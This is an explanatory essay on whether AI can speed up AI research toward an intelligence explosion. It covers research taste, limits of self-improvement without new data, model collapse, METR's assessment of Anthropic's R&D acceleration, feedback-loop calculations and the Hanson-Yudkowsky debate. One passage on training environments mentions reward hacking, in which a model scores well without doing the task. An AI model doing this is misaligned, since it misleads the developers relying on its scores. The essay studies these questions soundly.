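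Stronger evidence about designing experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out, so the models' coding skill didn't affect the outcome. The best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. The margin of error on that ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.4, so Opus 5.5 was probably ahead, but it isn't clear by how much.

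The best models' figure on this measure, which was 2.3 for Opus 5.5, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, however, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both could be true if extra experiments raise scores only slowly, because matching a slightly better score would then take a lot of extra computing power.

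Sherburn's models didn't have to choose the problem, and choosing problems may be where people are furthest ahead of AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science is very different from AI research, but Anthropic describes the same division in its own work, where choosing goals is still one of the largest gaps between Claude and skilled people.

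### Will the human share keep shrinking?

On one view, some of these tasks will still need people. Nobody can quickly check whether a research question was worth asking, so it is hard to train a model to ask good ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the shadow evaluations, notes that it is often not immediately clear whether research has succeeded. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case further progress could require a new idea as important as the Transformer.

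Anthropic thinks Claude will probably develop good taste in choosing research directions, and that it might not matter much if it doesn't. It believes most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people spend their time on the few per cent of the work that involves setting directions, each of them can direct far more research than before, which Anthropic calls "compounding acceleration".

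The first part of this argument conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two changes accounted for most of the measured gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. If a few major ideas matter that much, the ability to find and recognise them could matter far more than the time spent on it suggests. The word "compounding" is also too strong. If the human share of the work stays at 5 per cent, research can become at most 20 times as fast when tasks can't replace each other, or 400 times as fast when they partly can (σ = 0.5). Either speed-up would be huge, but it would eventually stop growing.

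The speed-up could still be enough for the kind of takeoff Bostrom described. A 20-fold speed-up would fit 30 years of unaided human progress into 18 months, and a 400-fold speed-up into about four weeks. Those figures assume almost unlimited AI labour and enough chips for all the experiments.

The other view is that research judgement is one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Anthropic compares it to explaining jokes, which models used to do badly. The results on choosing next steps and designing experiments support this view, as does the improvement between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 on the scientists' problems. Some tasks also now take less human time. In METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people randomly assigned to speed up a training program with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those assigned Claude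 Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

AI reviewers could help to close the rest of the gap if they can recognise good research, because companies could then use their verdicts to train models that produce it. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations were usually right to reject the agents' papers, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

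There is fairly good evidence that humans do a shrinking share of the research once someone has chosen the problem, but the evidence is much weaker for choosing the problem, where hardly anyone has measured progress. If AI chooses problems badly, companies might compensate by letting it pursue many more questions and keeping whatever works. Suppose one in three of a good researcher's projects succeeds, but only one in twelve of an AI's. The AI can produce as many successes by running four times as many projects, but it will need about four times as much computing power for experiments.

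## Can an AI get smarter without new data from the world?

The obstacles discussed so far all slow the search for better methods. Benthall raises a different problem: an AI that only modifies itself learns nothing new about the world, however good its methods are.

Benthall treats prediction as a central part of intelligence and models a predictor with Bayes' theorem:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

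H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(H|D) is its probability afterwards. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data.

Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the patients who have it and 9 per cent of those who don't. After one positive test, a patient has about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease. A more intelligent machine can't improve on that figure by thinking about the test longer. A second positive test, if its errors are independent of the first, raises the figure to about 50 per cent.

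In this model, how well an AI predicts depends on the accuracy of its calculations, their speed, its prior and its data. It can improve accuracy only until its calculations are perfect, and speed only up to the maximum its hardware allows. It can't improve its prior by reasoning, because the prior is whatever it assumed before it had any evidence. Data have no upper limit but must come from outside. Benthall concludes that the barriers to self-modification are too high for it alone to cause an explosion, and that policy should focus on access to data and computing hardware, but concedes that the argument isn't decisive.

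### How far away are the limits?

When Benthall presented the paper online, one reader objected that it showed only that improvement must stop somewhere. An AI might become far more intelligent than any person long before it reached the limits on accuracy and speed. Another reader pointed out that, to prevent an explosion, prediction would have to get harder to improve at least in proportion to intelligence, and in the range that matters. Benthall offers little evidence about that range.

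Perfect reasoning looks easy in the disease example because there are only two hypotheses. A scientist faces so many possible explanations that nobody can do the calculation exactly, and some people approximate it much better than others. An AI could improve its approximations a great deal without any new data.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality might seem to rule this out, since it implies that no way of processing data can extract more information about the world than the data contain. But Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that the theorem doesn't determine how much of that information a reasoner can find in a limited time. Their example is a list of n positions, exactly one of which has a mark. The list contains the full answer, but someone who can check only b positions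 learns on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits of information. If the list has 1,024 positions, checking half of them gives 5.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify the marked one. More computing gives the rest.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and similar games by learning from the rules alone, without any human games. By the standard measures it gained almost no information, because a short set of rules and a short training program determined everything it learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. By this measure, computation can create information.

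Benthall's claim about the prior is also weaker in practice than in his model. The nearest thing a language model has to a prior is its network design and training procedure, which affect what patterns it learns easily. Developers change these regularly. They could choose between designs using only old data, by training each design on part of the data and testing how well it predicts the rest. This would produce a system that predicts better without new data, even if, as a strict Bayesian could reply, the true prior covers all the designs and never changes.

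Evidence suggests that models could learn considerably more from existing data. Earlier work cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that repeating the same text about four times in training is nearly as good as using new text, but that further repetition soon helps much less. Better methods get more out of repeated data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) matched a standard method's results with about a fifth of the data, partly by averaging the predictions of several models. *q0* (2026) reported roughly 12 times the data efficiency of a different baseline after 256 passes through the data, spread over several models.

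These experiments were small. The methods save data by using much more computing power, so they would help less in a takeoff where chips were already the scarce resource.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

A more recent form of the objection starts from how AI has improved. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came largely from better training data. For example, Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which are more plentiful and much closer to benchmark tasks. Millidge based this judgement on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same amount of compute.

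*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small version of that test, using public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Training was 12 times as efficient with the newest data as with the oldest, but only 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest. The gap may be smaller for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. The experiment also did not measure one of the main benefits of newer designs: they make very large training runs possible.

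Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes, neither of them to the data, produced most of the gain in training efficiency, which seems to conflict with this. But they measured how well models predict text, and better data may do more to improve scores on practical tasks. Fogelson, a co-author, has said they don't claim that data must explain the rest of the gain. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, thinks both explanations are partly right. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause of the latest gains, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

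Even if Millidge is right, "better data" often means a better selection of existing text, not new information about the world. Most of the text collections in the experiment were different selections from the same copy of the web. AI could do much of this selecting itself by training small models on different selections and comparing the results. But selection can't keep producing large gains from a fixed stock of text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (*Will we run out of data?*, 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and expected developers to have used all of it by some time between 2026 and 2032.

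Companies also buy new data from experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) described recruiters offering civil rights lawyers that rate to teach and grade models. Mercor, which supplies such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 per cent on a year earlier, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, which cited The Information. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that build AI models.

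Millidge sees the need for so much expert work as a sign that models still can't learn efficiently. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and Millidge doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. This is a stronger objection than Benthall's, because it concerns what today's models need rather than what a perfect reasoner would need. It would be much weaker if models could learn expert skills from their own attempts.

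### How models make their own training signal

A model can learn from its own output only if something else determines which output is good. Zenil and colleagues show why imitation isn't enough. Let Q be the distribution of text that a model produces, and train a successor, R, to predict that text. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the first model's text is, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the first model. It is zero when they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

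Real successors can be worse than copies, because they learn from a limited sample that leaves out some rarer outputs. Over many generations, the outputs can lose their variety, which researchers call model collapse. In a simple version where each model learns only from N samples of the previous model's output, variety falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average.

A little outside data can prevent this, even if its share keeps shrinking. In another of Zenil and colleagues' models, each generation mixes outside data with the previous model's output. If the outside share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 generations. If the share falls faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error never goes away.

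The correction can also come from an automatic check. To train a model to program, a company might have it attempt each problem 16 times. A computer tests the resulting programs, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. If it solves the problem one time in a million, it will almost never have a success to learn from. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning became practical partly because language models had become good enough to succeed sometimes.

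In mathematics and games, a model can also train without examples written by people, but something other than the model determines whether its output is correct. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of the model's confidence, and the rules of chess determine who has won.

Zenil and colleagues accept all of this. They say a singularity isn't near without systems that build explicit theories or programs and test them, but they count any neural network that does this as such a system. They also consider recent models such as Fable and Astra no longer purely statistical, though still limited. Their proof therefore applies to a model trained only to imitate itself, and AI companies don't train their best models that way.

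Companies are extending automatic checking beyond code and mathematics by building artificial workplaces, such as replicas of popular websites, where software can check whether a model completed a task. Epoch AI reports that tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets are a fast-growing category. The people it interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. They also found it hard to produce more of these environments without lowering their quality. AI might help with both problems, but a model that helps write its own tests could also pass on its mistakes.

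Good tests don't guarantee steady progress either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes small models that got better at automatically graded programming problems and then collapsed when they optimised too narrowly for the reward. Nearly all of the evidence came from one family of models and one simple training method, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

### When the answer takes years

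Some questions have no quick test. A trial of whether a drug helps patients survive for five years takes at least five years. A plant breeder who gets one harvest a year can compare a thousand varieties at once, but ten rounds of breeding, each building on the last, still take ten years. A manager who reorganises a company may never find out what would have happened otherwise.

AI could reduce the number of trials by choosing them better, or replace some of them with simulations. But a simulation can only test an idea reliably if it already includes whatever factors determine the result. In open-ended science, researchers often don't know what those factors are. Zenil and colleagues note that researchers may first have to work out what to measure and build the instruments to measure it.

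AI research is unusual because most of its experiments run on computers. The outside data an AI needs to improve AI are largely the results of training runs, so a shortage of data here is mostly a shortage of computing power. The main exception is testing whether a new model is better at something like medicine or management, where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

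This could make progress very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think that the narrow capabilities used in AI research are more likely to accelerate soon than the broad ones used in the rest of the economy. They suggest that AI could solve long-standing problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, their condition is

(total strength of the feedback loops) + (change in pass-through) > 1

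Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. The second term is the percentage change in pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the loops have a strength of 1.2, so efficiency gains are accelerating, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency cuts pass-through by 0.5 per cent because the data for broad skills are running short. The total is 1.2 minus 0.5, or 0.7, which is below 1, so broad capabilities improve more and more slowly even though algorithms are improving faster.

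That would not be the explosion Bostrom described, because superintelligence also requires the broad capabilities. It could still transform software and mathematics, and it might look like an explosion to anyone who relied on automatically scored benchmarks. It could also continue for a long time, since nothing in the loop depends on the skills that lag behind.

The gains could spread to other kinds of problems, since skills learned on one kind sometimes help with another. Finzi and colleagues argue that data with more learnable structure give a model more reusable parts, although they don't claim that this guarantees better performance on any particular task. A company that earns more from its coding models can also pay for more experts, laboratories and trials, but progress by this route can go only as fast as the experts work and the trials run.

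AI could also learn from doing the work. A million copies of a model working for a month would gain more than 80,000 years of combined experience, if developers could find a way to train on it. This would help most in jobs where results come quickly, because running more copies wouldn't shorten the wait to find out whether a five-year business plan had worked.

The most important possibility is that an AI discovers a better way to learn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built to score well on narrow benchmarks might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such algorithms are probably possible, because people learn many skills from far fewer examples than language models need. An algorithm like this would answer Millidge's objection, because an AI using it could learn a profession from a modest amount of experience instead of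 needing experts to cover every task.

With such an algorithm, Bostrom's explosion could happen even if medicine still advanced at the pace of clinical trials. Superintelligence is defined by ability, and an AI could be far better than any human at designing trials and learning from them while still having to wait for the results. But nobody has shown that optimising for quick tests leads to such an algorithm. A method that raises scores on short programming problems might not help a model learn from a few slow and ambiguous results, and developers would need some of those results to find out.

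## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The best public evidence comes from a single company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how quickly the company was improving its models and how much AI contributed. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined.

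### What METR measured

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its public models for the study.

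The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in its analysis.

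Those choices make a bigger difference. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumed the difficulty of the test tasks was distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the newest tasks are far harder than the older ones, solving them counts as a large gain and recent progress looks fast, but it looks steadier if they are only a little harder.

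When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would mean the pooled figure understates Anthropic's progress. METR also notes that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks, and that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could have exaggerated the change.

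The doubling may also include a one-off jump. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump alone doesn't fit, because later unreleased models continued the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding these models moved the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

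### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was by then speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

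The people METR interviewed didn't agree on the cause. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described early signs that it might soon. So the speed-up METR describes comes mainly from AI helping people.

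In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may come from a training method that OpenAI adopted earlier, rather than from AI doing research. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the public ECI roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, around the time it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody attributed this to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so each company has had one doubling.

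This is a good explanation for late 2025, when METR also thinks other factors mattered, but it is less clear that it explains the pace a year later. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the delay needs explaining too, although getting this training right at a large scale might have taken longer. OpenAI is the best test of the two explanations. Its researchers also use strong coding models, so if AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's should have risen a second time. nostalgebraist points out that the industry's leading edge is not moving four times as fast as before 2024.

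### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where the redactions mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research progress, forecasts for a future model, and details of possible bottlenecks.

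Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI trend but not the main reasons for crediting AI with most of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the objections about computing power and tasks that resist automation, but without the analysis, outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out.

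METR controlled its own conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to think it was pressured into a result it didn't believe. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

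In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate, which the public report left out but METR read in the private version, was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

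### Why researchers might have to be ten times as fast

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in three steps that a doubled pace implies a far larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better methods and more training compute, and AI has sped up only the methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute's contribution continues at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

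Developing better methods requires experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally and can partly replace each other, so research effort is √(K × L), where K is compute and L is labour. If K doesn't grow any faster than before, doubling research effort takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The table shows how much this result depends on its assumptions. It assumes that methods used to contribute half of the progress.

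| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in methods | Labour speed-up if labour's weight is 2/3 | If its weight is 1/2 | If its weight is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 125 |

Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the figure in the middle column rises from 2.6 to 25. The weight on labour matters about as much. If that weight is a third, as the estimate of researchers' share of training costs would imply, a doubled pace corresponds to a 27-fold increase in labour.

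Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When methods improve faster, researchers use up the easier ideas faster, so the help from AI must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that this adjustment raises today's figure from between 4 and 9 to about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

A rough calculation suggests that this step could matter more than Cotra allows. Suppose research effort used to triple every year, and methods now improve 2.5 times as fast. To sustain that pace, effort must also grow 2.5 times as fast, or nearly 16-fold a year. Chips and human staff still provide only a threefold increase, so the remaining factor of five must come from AI. With equal weights, AI's boost to labour would have to rise 27-fold over the year. A boost that starts at 6 would have to reach about 14 after three months, 32 after six months and almost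 170 after a year. That last figure is far beyond anything reported at Anthropic. So if these assumptions are roughly right, AI can't have been responsible for the full speed-up throughout the year, which supports METR's view that other factors came first.

A tenfold boost in this sense also speeds up research much more than having ten times the staff would. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

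If AI did cause most of the speed-up, the strictest version of the computing-power objection is wrong. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so methods could never improve 2.5 times as fast. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's work on software explosions, makes this point in *Updates from METR report* (2026) about bottlenecks that some economists have proposed. But a weaker bottleneck could still appear later, which Davidson had always thought more plausible. With an elasticity of 0.8, the limit is a 16-fold increase, and Anthropic's research would still be well short of it.

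### Can people tell how much faster they work?

Cotra notes that ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence. It is also unclear whether the employees meant what Cotra means, since someone who writes code 12 times as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for experiments.

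The same problem affected an earlier figure. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff could do all their work, including thinking, writing and meetings, four times as fast. The post calls a fourfold gain in that sense very unlikely.

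A 2025 trial by METR gives good reason to distrust such estimates. Experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than today's, so its finding of a slowdown is out of date. When METR (2026) tried to repeat it, some developers expected so much from AI that they avoided taking part or left out the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound. Trials like this are the best alternative to self-reports, which are likely to be too high, but they had become likely to produce estimates that are too low.

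Even an accurate report of speed can overstate how much AI helps. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build ten charts in a day that would have taken ten days by hand. If nobody would have made more than one of them by hand, the engineer works ten times as fast but produces much less than ten times the value. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the productivity gains reported in the survey ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Measures of speed can also understate AI's benefit, because they miss cases where AI lets people do more valuable work.

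METR (2026) had already found, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Respondents in similar surveys had also been poorly calibrated.

The companies publish figures from their own records too, which don't depend on anyone's impression:

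- By Anthropic's classification, the share of its research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months.
- In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as much code as before, and Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of it.
- Tom's Hardware reported that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026.
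- In a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview raised it about 52-fold the following April.

No outsider has audited these figures, and none of them measures the speed of research. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores quality. The training-code test has a clear score, and AI does best on tasks that have one. For the first figure, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI does help with the rest, so the true effect is probably larger, but the figure doesn't show how much larger. It is better evidence of how quickly AI is taking over tasks than of how much faster research has become.

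Counting discoveries would avoid relying on self-reports or company records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate. Measuring output rather than activity is sensible, but this method works less well for AI research, because companies keep their most useful algorithms secret. The public record could stay flat while progress inside the companies sped up. It could also rise because people used AI to find many minor results that nobody had thought worth the effort.

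### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration can be written as

(return to research) × e × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

where e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. They take the return to research to be 1. For the last term they use 6.5, from a comparison of models' ECI scores with their training compute, in which each doubling of compute goes with about 4.5 more points. They assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The condition becomes

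1 × e × 6.5 > 1

so e must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. That raises algorithmic efficiency by about 15 per cent, which is enough to add another point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from one to the other had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

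To estimate the actual value of e, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If those 16 points produced the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9 per cent, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. This is well below 15 per cent, even using the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. The 9 per cent also covers only labour, so if labour has half the weight in research, each point adds about 4.5 per cent to total effort.

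Another method they describe gives an even lower estimate of e. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If companies spend their money efficiently, e equals that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. At 30 per cent, this share would have to be just over half to meet the condition. At 15 per cent, even a share of 100 per cent would fall slightly short.

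No company has published the share of its research compute that AI coding models use. OpenAI reported that its internal coding models were using 100 times as much of its research compute as six months earlier, which suggests that the share is rising very fast. But this also means that the models used at most 1 per cent at the start, and OpenAI did not say what share they had reached.

METR's finding is a reason to revisit this estimate. dprkay puts the recent trend on the AECI at about 29 points a year. Suppose one AECI point equals one ECI point, Cotra is right about a tenfold boost to labour, and the whole boost arrived during that year. If labour and compute have equal weight, total research effort rose about 3.2-fold (√10), which is only 4 per cent per point. If the whole boost arrived in the last six months, the figure is 8 per cent. It exceeds 15 per cent only if the boost arrived in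 those six months and research effort depends on labour alone, so that researchers never need more chips for their experiments.

The threshold could also be lower than 15 per cent. Estimates of the return to research vary widely, and if it is 2 instead of 1, e only has to exceed about 8 per cent, which is roughly the six-month figure. Lifland and colleagues also argue that each new ECI point must recently have been adding more to research than the one before. If so, averages over the past year understate the current value.

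So METR's finding weakens the September verdict but doesn't overturn it. Davidson reaches a similar view by considering each step of the loop separately. The evidence is now much stronger that more capable models add a lot to research labour, but only a little stronger that extra labour speeds up research without extra chips. Davidson thinks the second claim could still turn out to be true or false.

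### A faster pace, or one that keeps rising?

Progress can double in speed and then stay at that speed. Suppose the three numbers in the condition multiply to 0.5. Each ECI point that comes from new chips and staff then improves the AI that does research enough to add another half point. That half point adds a quarter, which adds an eighth, and so on, for a total of two points including the first. If chips and staff keep growing as before, progress eventually settles at twice its old pace. In general, if the three numbers multiply to s, and s is between 0 and 1, the loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s).

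| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

The 9 per cent figure gives a loop strength of just under 0.6, and an eventual pace between two and two and a half times the old one. METR's doubled pace is therefore about what the September estimate would have predicted, even though that estimate implied no self-sustaining acceleration. If the pace has settled, METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3, corresponds to loops too weak to sustain themselves.

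The pace may not have settled. If the loop's strength is already above 1, or soon will be, the pace will keep rising beyond double. To tell whether it has settled, METR would need to know whether progress was faster in October 2026 than in the spring. The AECI trend can't show this, because METR's figure of 1.9 is an average for the whole period since October 2025. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress as roughly linear both before and after the change, but the data are sparse and noisy. The overall pace could also have stayed level while AI's contribution grew, if the other causes of the late-2025 speed-up were fading.

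Even if progress were accelerating, that would not show whether an intelligence explosion will follow. As AI takes over more research tasks, the strength of the loop might rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and stop there, and progress would speed up for a while before levelling off. The numbers of chips and human staff also grew throughout the period METR studied. If they stopped growing, progress with a loop strength of 0.5 would gradually slow.

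A company could test this more directly by measuring how much each new model adds to the same kind of research, with staff and chips held fixed. The condition depends on how much the latest ECI point adds, and averages over the last 16 or 29 points could miss a recent change.

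## How fast would it go, and in one project or across the economy?

A takeoff could happen inside one company that leaves everyone else behind, or across an economy in which many firms improve together. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about which to expect, first in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and then in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains both exchanges.

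### One system or many innovators?

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improved versions to itself and repeats the process until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. People have always used tools to make better tools, but by his count only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have substantially raised the world's growth rate.

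Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right ideas long before almost anyone else, yet lost most of the team's funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen modern software. Building an AI, like building most tools, would take "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

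Hanson extrapolated from the pace of earlier transitions and thought the next one might bring an economy that doubles every month or so, which would multiply output a thousandfold in ten months. The dispute was mainly about whether one project could grow that fast alone.

Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect AI to follow past growth rates. He argued that even writing and science had hardly changed the brains that make discoveries, whereas an AI might redesign itself completely.

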